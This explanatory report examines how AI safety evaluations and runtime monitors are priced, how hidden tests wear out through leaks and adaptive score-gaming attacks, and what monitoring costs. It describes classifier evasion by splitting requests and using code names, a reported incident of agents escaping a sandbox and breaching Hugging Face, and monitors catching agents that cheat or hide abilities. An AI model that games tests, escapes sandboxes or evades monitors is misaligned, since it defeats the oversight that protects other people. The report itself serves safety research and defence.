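# Paying for AI safety tools independently of how much they are used

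## What AI safety tools cost and how they are paid for now

AI safety tools are products and services that test, monitor or filter an AI system to find or prevent harm. Large cloud companies sell some of them, small security firms sell others, and nonprofits do much of the outside testing of the most capable models. Tool developers, the organisations that make and maintain these tools, earn money in different ways. The cloud companies mostly charge by volume, so they earn a little more from each extra check. Other developers charge a flat licence or a fee per job, and a few rely on donations. Decoupled payment, which drug policy specialists call delinkage, means paying a developer an amount that does not depend on how much the product is used. Whether this suits a safety tool depends largely on what the tool does and where its costs come from.

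### Evaluation services and monitors

An evaluation service tests an AI system and reports the results. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests whether AI models could help someone do serious harm with biology, and whether the models' safeguards work. Before an AI company releases a model, SecureBio asks for a copy as close as possible to the version customers will use, and another without safety filters, because users may later find a way round the filters. It runs its test questions, analyses the answers and, where publication is safe, writes its own public report. The company can ask SecureBio to take trade secrets out of that report, but cannot have bad results removed. SecureBio shares some of its questions and keeps others secret. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on the secret ones, the shared ones have probably leaked.

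A monitor checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions while the system runs. The cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells one called Bedrock Guardrails. The price list in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* gives the example of a customer support chatbot that answers 1,000 questions an hour. The chatbot's owner chooses which kinds of harmful content and which topics to block, and the software then scans every question and reply. The filters run 24,000 times a day on questions alone, whereas SecureBio might examine a model once, in the days before its release.

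### Building a tool and running it once more

Most of the money spent on an evaluation pays for experts, and much of it is spent before the first test. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) gives a rare set of figures, for an agent that drafts notes for doctors inside a patient record system. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours writing scoring guides case by case. At an assumed $100 an hour, their time would have cost about $92,000. The computing needed to produce and score some 57,000 notes, across seven versions of the agent, cost about $25,000, or 44 cents a note. The clinicians' time is a fixed cost, so it does not rise with the number of notes the hospital scores.

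The European Commission's contract for biological evaluations shows what else goes into building such a test. Over three years, SecureBio, part of the group that won the contract, will write new tests for dangers that existing ones miss, check their quality, have human experts take them so that AI systems' scores can be compared with theirs, and build the software that runs them.

Developers also have to keep their tests up to date. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, measures them by the length of the tasks they can finish. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind its original measure took human contractors eight hours or less, and that METR had to build new ones as AI capabilities advanced. Commercial developers have upkeep too. Advai, a British firm that sells testing software and filters, issues an update every two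 weeks. These recurring costs depend on the pace of AI progress and hardly at all on the number of customers.

The marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more use, looks very different for the two sorts of tool. For a monitor, it is almost entirely the cost of computing. OpenAI has released a small model called gpt-oss-safeguard, which sorts text according to a written policy. AWS charges any customer $0.07 per million tokens read and $0.20 per million written to run the smaller version, according to its August 2026 price list. A token is a fragment of a word, averaging about four characters of English. At that rate, reading a 1,500-character reply costs less than three thousandths of a cent, not counting the charges for reading the policy and writing the verdict. AWS's own cost is presumably lower still.

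Each additional use of an evaluation mostly takes more of people's time. In another worked example from AWS, comparing two models on 50 prompts, with a person rating each pair of answers, costs $0.56 for computing and $10.50 for the raters. Specialists charge far more than raters. Razorthorn's *AI Red Teaming*, listed in the British government's supplier catalogue as of August 2026, offers consultants who attack an AI system to find its weaknesses, at £950 to £1,250 a unit a day.

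Software can take over some of this work. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes a test in which one language model plays the customer and another marks the conversation. A run of 108 conversations took 12 minutes and cost $0.17, while one human evaluator would take an estimated 27 hours and cost $540, assuming $20 an hour. A virologist would charge more than that, so the gap could be wider for specialist testing, if software could do the specialist's job at all. A contract that sets a fee per use for an evaluation service has to specify what counts as a use, because one more use may mean rerunning a finished test for cents, or it may mean a new engagement, with several days of specialist work on a model nobody outside the company has seen.

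### What developers charge

Vendors normally charge for monitors by volume, and Microsoft's filter, Azure AI Content Safety, is typical. As of November 2026, Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety pricing* sets the charge per 1,000 "text records" of up to 1,000 characters each, so a message of 7,500 characters counts as eight records. The first 5,000 records a month are free. Microsoft's *Azure AI Services*, the price list for the Chinese version of its cloud, updated on 8 July 2026, gives a rate of ¥10.18 per 1,000 transactions for the first million, dropping in steps to ¥4.07 beyond ten million.

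Prices for this sort of filtering have fallen a long way. Microsoft launched its service at $0.75 per 1,000 records (Zarfati, 2023, *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*). By August 2025 a volunteer on a Microsoft support forum was quoting $0.38, in a thread started by Dziaugys (2025), *Why are Content Safety input tokens so expensive?*. AWS cut the price of its content filter by 80 per cent and its off-limits topics filter by 85 per cent, both to $0.15 per 1,000 units (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%*, 2024), which implies earlier prices of $0.75 and $1.00. Both filters still cost $0.15 in August 2026, though AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* for its separate European cloud listed them at about €0.26 in July. Google is the cheapest of the three companies. Google Cloud's *Model Armor*, which filters prompts and replies, cost $0.10 per million tokens in August 2026 after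 a free monthly allowance of two million. One AWS filter costs around $0.60 per million tokens when its units are full, although the products do not check for quite the same things.

These sums are small, but whether a buyer notices them depends on what the AI model itself costs. For the support chatbot, with questions of 200 characters and replies of 1,500, AWS calculates that the two filters together cost $0.90 an hour. If the chatbot runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, at the standard rate of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the model costs about $5.80 an hour and the filters add 16 per cent. On OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, the model costs about $0.50 an hour and the filters nearly triple the bill. Real chatbots usually send long standing instructions with every question, which raises the model's share of the bill. As models get cheaper, a filter whose price stays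 the same becomes a larger part of what the buyer pays.

Some customers buy a fixed quantity in advance. Microsoft offers a yearly commitment that covers up to 720 million text records, for a version of the software that runs without an internet connection. DeMichillie (2025), in *Azure AI Content Safety*, an analyst's report on the pricing, judged the discounted tier suitable only for customers whose use is very high and very steady. Google Cloud includes three billion tokens a month of Model Armor in its security subscriptions and charges the usual $0.10 per million after that. This payment is partly decoupled from use, because the customer pays a fixed amount plus a charge for any use above the allowance. The allowance would cost about $300 a month at the ordinary rate, which is generous for a small company, but a very large one would soon use it up.

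Some tools are sold under flat licences with no listed charge for usage. As of August 2026, Advai lists its testing and monitoring software at £30,000 per licence per month, with no price per test. *AI pricing models*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, describes how sellers charging flat fees can lose money on customers whose heavy use costs more to serve than they pay. This risk is smaller when customers supply the computers.

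Evaluations that need people usually carry a fee for each engagement. In 2024 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology awarded a £160,750 contract for human experts to help test the security of AI models by attacking them. A much larger British contract, listed on Contracts Finder as *Gen AI Safety, Rapid Research Lab*, was worth £1.5 million for the four months from December 2024 to March 2025. It let the parties choose a fixed price or payment for time and materials for each piece of work. A fixed price per engagement is still payment by use over a developer's whole year, since a second engagement brings a second fee. SecureBio asks companies to cover its costs for some assessments and takes no money for others, and payment never depends on the result.

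METR is the clearest case of a developer funded mainly by donations. As of November 2026, it takes no money from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free computing credit from them. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

Some tools cost their users nothing extra. Microsoft's cloud applies a default content filter to OpenAI's models at no additional charge, according to a volunteer moderator's January 2025 reply to Singh (2025), in *Are we charged of the customized or the defaultV2 content filter*. As of June 2026, Microsoft's *Observability in Foundry Control Plane pricing overview* also lists no charge for monitoring on the company's platform for building AI applications. Microsoft charges by usage for safety evaluations on the same platform. Anyone can download OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard for free and run it, but someone still has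 to pay for the computer it runs on.

### The two links between use and money

That last case shows that "paying by use" can refer to two different links. The first is between use and the developer's income, so that the developer earns more when people use the tool more. The second is between use and the user price, which is what a user pays for one more use. In an ordinary sale, the user's payment is the developer's income, so it is easy to treat the two links as one. A third party, such as a government, a donor or a hosting company, can create one link without the other.

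| | The user pays for each extra use | The user pays nothing for an extra use |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer earns more from each extra use** | AWS sells its own filters at $0.15 per 1,000 units | A public fund pays the developer for every check that an AI company runs (hypothetical) |
| **The developer earns nothing more from an extra use** | A customer pays AWS by the token to run gpt-oss-safeguard, and OpenAI's free licence asks for no share | Donors fund METR, whatever number of evaluations it runs |

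Strictly, decoupled payment refers to the bottom row, because it determines only what the developer receives, not what the user pays. Advai's licence also belongs in the bottom right cell for a customer who already has one and wants to run another test. Microsoft's free default filter is harder to place. The user pays nothing extra for it, but it runs on traffic that Microsoft charges for, so Microsoft's income rises as the filter processes more. A buyer who wanted to move the filter into the bottom row would have to change how Microsoft charges for the models.

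Neither a flat fee nor free service makes an evaluator independent of its client. A developer paid a flat annual fee still needs the client to renew next year, and a client that pays nothing may still control access to the model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from September 2026, reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model and that SecureBio got four, although by the evaluators' own standard 20 or more are often necessary.

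### Two opposite reasons to decouple

People propose decoupling developers' income from use for two opposing reasons. The older one comes from antibiotics, where every course of treatment gives bacteria another chance to become resistant, but a company paid by the pack has an incentive to sell more. Some safety tools may have the same weakness. A secret test becomes less informative to the buyer after AI companies have had many chances to learn its contents, yet a developer that charges per run profits from each of those chances. The remedy is to stop tying the developer's income to use. The price users pay can stay the same, and probably should, because it limits use.

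The other reason is that a price can put people off a tool they should use more. In September 2025 a customer of Microsoft's cloud tried out three AI agents in a chat of about ten exchanges and the next morning found a €10 charge for safety evaluation, which he had not knowingly requested. noirot (2025), in *Agent playground billing with an outrageous unexpected charge*, worked out that the safety check cost about €20 per million tokens, against €3 for the model it was checking. He found the setting and told other users how to switch the check off, and a moderator working for Microsoft later posted the same instructions. Microsoft's *Achieve End-to-End Observability in Azure AI Foundry* (2025) had already published the price in May, at $20 per million tokens read and $60 per million written. In the thread that Dziaugys started, about safety checks that cost ten times everything else on the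 bill, the official advice on saving money included checking only the user's message or only the model's reply, and checking only a sample of low-risk traffic.

Two complaints on a support forum cannot show how common this is, and noirot was experimenting, with no customers to protect. Still, charging users for each check can give them a reason to turn the checks off, and the solution here is to remove that charge. Paying Microsoft a fixed sum would not have lowered noirot's bill if he were still charged per check. If someone else had paid Microsoft for each check, he would have had no financial reason to turn the checks off, and Microsoft would have had a reason to keep them on. The same arrangement would be a mistake for a secret test, since it would give the AI company free attempts and the test's developer a reason to encourage them.

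## Tests that lose value when they are reused

The case for limiting use applies mainly to hidden tests, whose items an evaluator keeps secret from the AI companies whose systems it measures. A company cannot prepare for questions it has never seen, so a good score should carry over to similar questions outside the test. Reuse can stop scores from carrying over in two ways. The items may leak, so that a model learns the answers. Or the items may stay secret while the company uses its scores to guide later attempts, until it arrives at a model that happens to suit these particular items. Using scores this way is called adaptive reuse.

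### How items leak

To test a commercial model, an evaluator usually has to send it the questions. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that measures AI reasoning with puzzles that people find easy, sends its "semi-private" tasks to outside companies' servers. It requires those companies to keep no data, but accepts that some tasks may leak over time. ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) about once a year, and it also compares scores on the semi-private tasks with scores on tasks it has published. Anyone can train a model on the published tasks, so if the gap narrows, the semi-private tasks may be losing value too.

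A leaked test item can help any company whose training data contains it, including companies that never took the test. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites warnings that leaks make models look more capable than they are unless evaluators protect, update or redesign their tests. It also describes an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, in which 54.5 per cent of those more than five years old no longer separated the leading models well, compared with 42.9 per cent of those less than two years old. Leaks may explain some of the difference, but scores on older tests would also bunch together near the maximum as models improved, even without leaks.

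### How scores wear out a test

Suppose that a test has n items, drawn at random from a large pool of possible items. A model's score is the share of the n items it gets right, and its true score is the share of the whole pool it would get right. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that the two differ by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). If a company submits k models, all chosen before it sees any score, the chance that at least one of the k scores is wrong by more than ε is at most k times as large. Setting that chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound from which Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, begin:

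ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

The error grows very slowly with the number of attempts k, as the square root of log(k)/n for a test of n items. With 2,000 items and 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), the score from a single attempt is accurate to about 3.0 percentage points. With 10,000 attempts fixed in advance, all 10,000 scores are accurate to about 5.7 points.

This calculation requires the models to be independent of the test items. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) puts this first among the conditions for generalising from a test score. A company that adjusts its model after each score breaks that condition. If it tries many small changes to the model's safeguards and keeps those that raise the score, some of the changes it keeps will make the model safer and others will only happen to suit these 2,000 items, and the score alone does not show which are which.

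Blum and Hardt describe an attack that exploits this. An attacker who knows nothing about the subject takes a test with two possible answers to each item. The attacker submits k sets of random answers and throws away those that score below 50 per cent. By luck, each remaining set is right on slightly more than half of these items. For the final submission, the attacker answers each item by a majority vote among the remaining sets.

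Each surviving set has an average edge of about 0.4/√n on each item. These edges add up in the vote in proportion to k, while the random noise grows only with √k. The attacker's true score is still 50 per cent, but the final score therefore rises above that by an amount roughly proportional to √(k/n), until it nears the top of the scale.

| Attempts on a 2,000-item test | Error if all attempts were fixed in advance (95% confidence) | Score that random guessing reaches through the vote |
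|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 points | 50% |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 55% |
| 1,000 | 5.1 points | 66% |
| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 90% |

In the worst case, an attacker who sees exact scores could work out the whole answer key in about 2,000 attempts by changing one answer at a time. At 10,000 attempts, √(k/n) is about 2.2, or 220 points on a 100-point scale, so the worst-case adaptive bound gives no guarantee.

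A test can be attacked this way even if an AI company submits a model instead of a list of answers and never sees the questions. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, carried out a version of the attack in which every attempt was a random rule for sending each question to one of two existing language models. They fixed the rules before the test began, used only the scores to identify the successful ones, and combined those by majority vote.

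### Giving out less information

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, records each competitor's best score so far. If a new attempt beats that score by more than a set margin, the Ladder reports the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old one. With a margin of 5 points, a competitor can see at most about 20 improvements, however many attempts it makes. This keeps the number of possible feedback histories relatively small, and so also the number of models a competitor could reach by following them. Blum and Hardt count the histories and apply the bound for fixed attempts to all of those models at once. The error then grows roughly with the cube root of log(k)/n.

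That is much better than √(k/n) when k is large, but the guarantee is loose. For 2,000 items and 10,000 attempts, the bound is about 30 points even with a well-chosen margin. The Ladder did much better in trials. Blum and Hardt adapted the voting attack to work against it and ran a simulated contest with 4,000 hidden answers. The Ladder's scores stayed about as accurate as they would have been for the same number of random attempts. They also ran it on 1,785 real entries to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle had.

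A competitor with several accounts can weaken this protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Any limit on a company's use of a test would therefore have to cover its subsidiaries and contractors.

The Ladder also returns the old, better score when a company submits a model that is less safe than its last one. This drawback matters more for safety than for competitions, because someone deciding whether to release the new model needs to know how that model did. An evaluator could use the Ladder for feedback during development, but would need a separate set of items for the release decision.

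*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the reusable holdout, in which the company first measures its model on data it can see. An algorithm called Thresholdout then compares that result with the model's result on the hidden data. If the two are within a threshold of each other, the algorithm returns the company's own figure, which reveals very little about the hidden data. If they are further apart, it returns the hidden result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget reaches zero. The threshold also includes random noise, which makes it harder to learn anything from a result that falls close to it.

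The limit therefore applies to wrong estimates. A company whose own measurements prove accurate can make a number of checks that grows exponentially with the number of hidden items. SecureBio already shares some of its questions and keeps others secret. It could in principle let companies measure themselves on the shared questions and check the results against the secret ones, provided that the two sets were similar.

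Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 10,000 hidden records with 10,000 random variables each. The labels were coin flips, so no method could truly do better than 50 per cent. When an analyst used the hidden records both to help choose 500 variables and to test the result, the reported accuracy was over 63 per cent. With Thresholdout, it was close to 50 per cent. The settings were looser than the proof requires, so support for using Thresholdout at this size comes from the experiment rather than the theorem.

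### Tests with several criteria

Safety evaluations often report several scores, because a model that refuses to help with biological weapons may still help with cyberattacks. Allouah and Duchi show that using several scores can undo most of the Ladder's advantage. When there is one overall score, an attempt reveals information about the test only if it sets a new record. But a model without a record average can still be the best for a user who cares mostly about one criterion, so scoring several criteria can let many more attempts reveal information.

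They calculate how many items an evaluator needs to track the best score under every possible weighting of the criteria. For a fixed number of criteria, the number of items grows only with log k, where k is the number of attempts. However, it grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Once the number of criteria reaches some multiple of log k, the number of items has to grow with √k. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten. This requirement remains even if the evaluator announces only which model is best, without any scores.

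Allouah and Duchi then ran their attack on saved results from four collections of language model tests, with five to ten criteria. They split the items into one part the attacker could reuse and another they held back. In one version, the attacker saw only overall scores that set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw all of an attempt's scores unless an earlier attempt had matched or beaten it on every criterion. A "false winner" is a final model that comes first on the reused items but not on the held-back ones. The score gap is the largest difference between the best scores on the two parts, and the table gives the level that 90 per cent of trials stayed below.

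| Collection | Score gap, several criteria | Score gap, overall score only | False winners, several criteria | False winners, overall score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61% |

The attacker's final model did not truly come first in any trial. Requiring a minimum improvement helped, as expected from the Ladder's design. On HELM Capabilities, a minimum of half a point cut false winners to 8 per cent with an overall score, but only to 67 per cent with several criteria. Larger minimums cut them further but also hid some real improvements.

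These were deliberate attacks, with 2,048 attempts on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development does the same damage by accident. An automated test that costs cents to rerun could easily be run that many times, while an evaluation that takes specialists several days will never come close.

### How much wear happens in practice

ARC Prize's first benchmark is the best-documented case of heavy reuse. Its private set had only 100 tasks and did not change after 2019. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) estimate in *ARC Prize 2024* that four competitions had returned about 10,000 scores on it, each of which could reveal a tiny amount about the hidden tasks. Even if competitors had fixed all their entries in advance, the formula above would guarantee the accuracy of those scores only to within about 25 points.

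The organisers describe this as a risk and did not measure the damage. ARC Prize (2024) also reports a separate weakness, which is that brute-force search had solved nearly half of the private tasks in 2020, before most of the reuse. Some evidence suggests that the inflation was modest. The best score in 2024 was 55.5 per cent on the private set and 53.6 per cent on a parallel leaderboard with different hidden tasks. The comparison is rough because the second leaderboard had different entrants and allowed them about 1,000 times as much computing. For the next version, the organisers used two separate sets of 120 tasks, one for scores during the competition and the other for the final result (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

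Other evidence suggests that theory exaggerates the problem. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) studied repeated scoring in over one hundred Kaggle competitions and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting"; that is, models had seldom become much better suited to the test items than to new data. Researchers have also built new versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two widely used collections of labelled images. Accuracy was 11 to 14 per cent lower on the new ImageNet and 3 to 15 per cent lower on the new CIFAR-10. But *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new images, and reports that the models kept their ranking.

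Fregonara and colleagues also trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of choosing a model's settings by its test score, which textbooks forbid. The scores rose, but in most cases by less than the ordinary variation between training runs, and the rankings barely changed. On CIFAR-10, this method picked the same model as the proper method nearly half the time.

One possible explanation is that competing models tend to make similar mistakes, so a thousand attempts explore far fewer than a thousand different possibilities. Another, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that researchers who act only on clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

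Hidden safety tests may still need protection. Kaggle's good record comes from tests with limits on how often people can submit. Fregonara and colleagues mostly compared 30 settings at a time, and the formula predicts little damage from so few. As Allouah and Duchi point out, experience with a single score may not carry over to tests with many criteria, and a great deal of money now depends on the rankings.

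Automation also removes the human habits that may have protected older tests. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies of self-improving AI systems and found that only 60 per cent reported results on tasks that had not been used to choose which changes to keep. It also cites experiments with REUSE, a procedure for deciding when to accept a change. Up to 20.7 per cent of the changes accepted by existing methods were mistakes, and REUSE reduced that to zero. A monitor can lose value in a similar way if a company uses its outputs to train the model being monitored.

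### How far the comparison with antibiotics goes

A test that has lost value through reuse is easier to replace than an antibiotic that has stopped working. The search for a new antibiotic takes years and may fail. An evaluator can pay experts to write new test items and can estimate the cost from the last set. That estimate becomes less reliable as models improve, because experts may struggle to write questions that are hard enough.

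Resistant bacteria also spread from one patient to another, whereas a company that learns from its own scores doesn't help its rivals. An evaluator can limit the test's loss of value to the company that caused it by giving each company its own items, or its own allowance of attempts on a shared set. This fails if items leak or if companies share what they learned. ARC Prize, for instance, requires winners to publish their code, so any part that happens to suit the hidden tasks becomes available to everyone.

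The argument for restricting use is therefore weaker for tests than for antibiotics. If new items are cheap, an evaluator may do better to allow more testing and replace the items more often. Restrictions make most sense where items take scarce experts a long time to write, or where a company can make thousands of attempts at almost no cost.

### Ways to limit use

The simplest measure is to limit the number of attempts. With 20 attempts on a 2,000-item test, the voting attack gains about two points, and a cleverer weighting of the votes gains nearly four. These gains are comparable to the uncertainty in a single honest score. ARC Prize goes further by telling companies that its evaluations are not a development tool, selecting which models to test, and basing each published score on a single run. Donations fund it, so it need not lose a fee when it turns a model away. A strict limit can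 harm safety, though, if a company that has fixed a dangerous fault has no attempts left to check the repair, so some attempts should be reserved for that purpose.

Coarser feedback allows more attempts for the same loss of value, but the rounding has to be substantial. The voting attack works whenever reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n, which is 2.2 points for 2,000 items, so Kaggle's rounding to five decimal places does not stop it. Reporting only a pass or a fail is much more effective because, as Dwork and colleagues observe, short answers allow few possible sequences of results. Twenty pass-or-fail results have about a million possible sequences, and putting a million into the formula for fixed attempts gives an error of 6.6 points, however the company uses the results. If each attempt instead gets separate verdicts on ten criteria, with 2,000 items for each criterion, the error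 rises to about 19 points.

A company told only that its model failed does not know what to repair. An evaluator could describe the type of fault without giving scores, though this gives the company less information. The evaluator also has to limit the detail in its public reports, because the company can read those too.

Fresh items protect against both leaks and adaptive reuse, but they use up the stock quickly. If 2,000 items are divided into ten sets of 200 and each set is used once, scores are accurate to only about 9.6 points. New sets must also match the old ones in difficulty, or a change in score may come from the items rather than the model. ARC Prize has found matching difficulty hard. When it checks an outside entry, it accepts a difference between public and semi-private scores of up to 10 points on its first benchmark, 3 on its second and 15 on its third. For a test that decides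 whether a company may release a model, limiting attempts and reporting only pass or fail probably gives the most protection for the money, with new items whenever there are signs of a leak.

Charging for each attempt can discourage idle reruns of a test that would otherwise cost cents. But it does little to restrain a large AI company, because an earlier release may be worth far more to the company than any likely fee. If the evaluator keeps the money as profit, it again has a reason to sell more attempts. Instead, the charge could equal the cost of replacing the worn items and go into a fund for new ones, while the evaluator's pay stays the same.

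## Whether to limit the use of monitors in deployment

A hidden test loses value when a company learns from its scores, but a monitor does not lose value just by running on live traffic. A model already in service does not change when the monitor flags one of its replies, so the monitor will keep working as well as before unless attackers find a way around it or the company uses its verdicts to train the model. Any case for limiting ordinary use therefore has to rest on the checks' cost and side effects.

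### What one more check costs

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a monitor that Anthropic built to block requests for dangerous information, such as how to make chemical or biological weapons. The monitor added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. Its successor adds about 1 per cent on Claude Opus 4 traffic, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

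Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) use a probe, a very small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally. The probe scores every exchange, and only the suspicious ones, about 5.5 per cent in a month of real traffic, go to a separate language model for a closer look. They estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small language model used as the monitor would need about 8 billion.

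Google DeepMind has had similar results in detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking everything with a model as capable as the one it watches could double the cost. They paired a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized model, and consulted Flash only when the probe was unsure. The pair cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and had a lower error rate, though the margins of error were wide.

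These figures apply to companies that run their own models. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also found large savings, but it assumed that the model's internal numbers are available without extra computation. An outside tool developer usually sees only the text and has to run a second model over it. That helps explain why the commercial filters described earlier can add 16 per cent or more to a chatbot's bill.

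Long sessions by AI agents can cost much more to check. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calculates a monitor's cost from the tokens it reads and writes, at prices that differ about tenfold between classes of model. A monitor that rereads the whole session after every new message reads (N + 1)/2 times as many tokens as one that reads each message once, where N is the number of messages and all are the same length. For 200 messages, that is about 100 times as many.

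Checking also takes time. If a check has to finish before the model replies, the user waits, and if it runs afterwards, harm may happen first. Anthropic's classifier checks the reply in batches while the model is writing it, so it can stop a harmful answer partway. OpenAI reviews its own coding agents afterwards. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that an earlier version of its monitor did this within 30 minutes of the end of a session. The current version checks at the end of each turn, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Since a single turn can last much longer than 30 minutes, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

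### Who benefits from the checks

In July 2026, agents running on an OpenAI research model escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour on the tests in which the incident began, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news report in Spanish.

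OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors switched on. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, an alert reached the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The replay was a favourable test of the monitors, because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved them. But even a much slower alert would have left hours to act.

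OpenAI would have paid for that monitoring, and Hugging Face would have received much of the benefit. A company that considers only its own costs and losses will therefore tend to monitor too little, and charging for each check makes this worse.

Other users of a monitor can benefit too, because each failure that someone finds can lead to an improvement for everyone. Testers found that they could get past Anthropic's first classifiers by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model use code names for chemicals. Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads the reply together with the request, and testers then found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt. But paid testers will not find everything. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) argues that some failures appear only in the full range of real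 use. A developer can learn from those failures only if customers keep the monitor on and report what it catches or misses.

### False alarms

A monitor that is cheap to run can still be expensive to use if people have to review what it flags. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. In ten million requests, it would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, or about 111 false alarms for each harmful request caught.

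If p is the share of requests that are harmful, r the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, then

false alarms per true alarm = f(1 − p) / (r·p)

| Harmful requests | Share caught | Harmless requests wrongly flagged | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 111 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 101 |
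| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 0.01% | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 1.1 |

When harm is this rare, the ratio depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on how much of the harm is caught. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alert, reviewing the alerts from ten million requests takes about 840 hours, or $42,000 at an assumed $50 an hour. Filtering those requests would cost $9,000 at the price AWS calculates for its example chatbot.

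Automatic refusals avoid the staff time but block some users' harmless requests. Anthropic's newer system refused 0.05 per cent of queries, or one in 2,000, during its month on real traffic. If harmful requests were as rare as in the example, nearly all of the refused queries were harmless.

Another solution is to put more automated review between the first flag and a person. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes review by probes, then a reviewing model, then an investigating agent, and finally people. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sets the probes to flag generously and also passes on a random 5 per cent of unflagged activity. The extra review can keep the number of alerts that reach people manageable. Over about five months, an earlier OpenAI monitor sent human reviewers roughly 1,000 of tens of millions of internal coding sessions, and many of those 1,000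 were deliberate tests. However, a low number of alerts does not show how much the monitor missed.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested how well language models find misbehaviour in agents' logs. With the false-alarm rate set at 5 per cent, the best models caught nearly all cheating on tasks and about 80 per cent of cases in which an agent hid its abilities. At that false-alarm rate, ten million harmless requests would produce 500,000 false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that these models are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case. An estimate needs only a random sample, so a company can limit its most expensive reviews and still make one.

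Deep reviews can be very expensive. Hall and Thompson report that the investigators of the Hugging Face incident spent about $400,000 running AI models to analyse some 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each.

### Privacy, evasion and other safeguards

False alarms also reduce privacy, because staff would read 111 harmless requests for every harmful one in the example above. How much a check intrudes depends on what happens to the text afterwards. Users lose little privacy if a probe produces a score and the company keeps nothing else, but they lose a lot if the company keeps a searchable archive of flagged conversations. Rules on who may read flagged text and how long the company keeps it protect users better than a limit on the number of checks.

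Attackers can learn to evade a monitor by trying requests until one gets through. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt in this way. This is probably the closest ordinary use comes to antibiotic resistance, since a successful trick can spread from one attacker to others. But checking fewer honest requests would not slow attackers down, and it would leave gaps for them to use. Suspending accounts that repeatedly trigger the monitor is more likely to help. Anthropic's testers needed about 198,000 attempts to find one serious weakness in the newer system, and few attackers could make that many if a few flags closed an account.

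Spending on monitors can also leave less for better safeguards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had moved "a lot of compute" to its new monitoring systems and to alignment research, in remarks quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. A company might also take less care over its sandboxes if it trusts a monitor to catch any escape. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats monitoring as one of several layers, alongside sandboxes and systems that block harmful actions.

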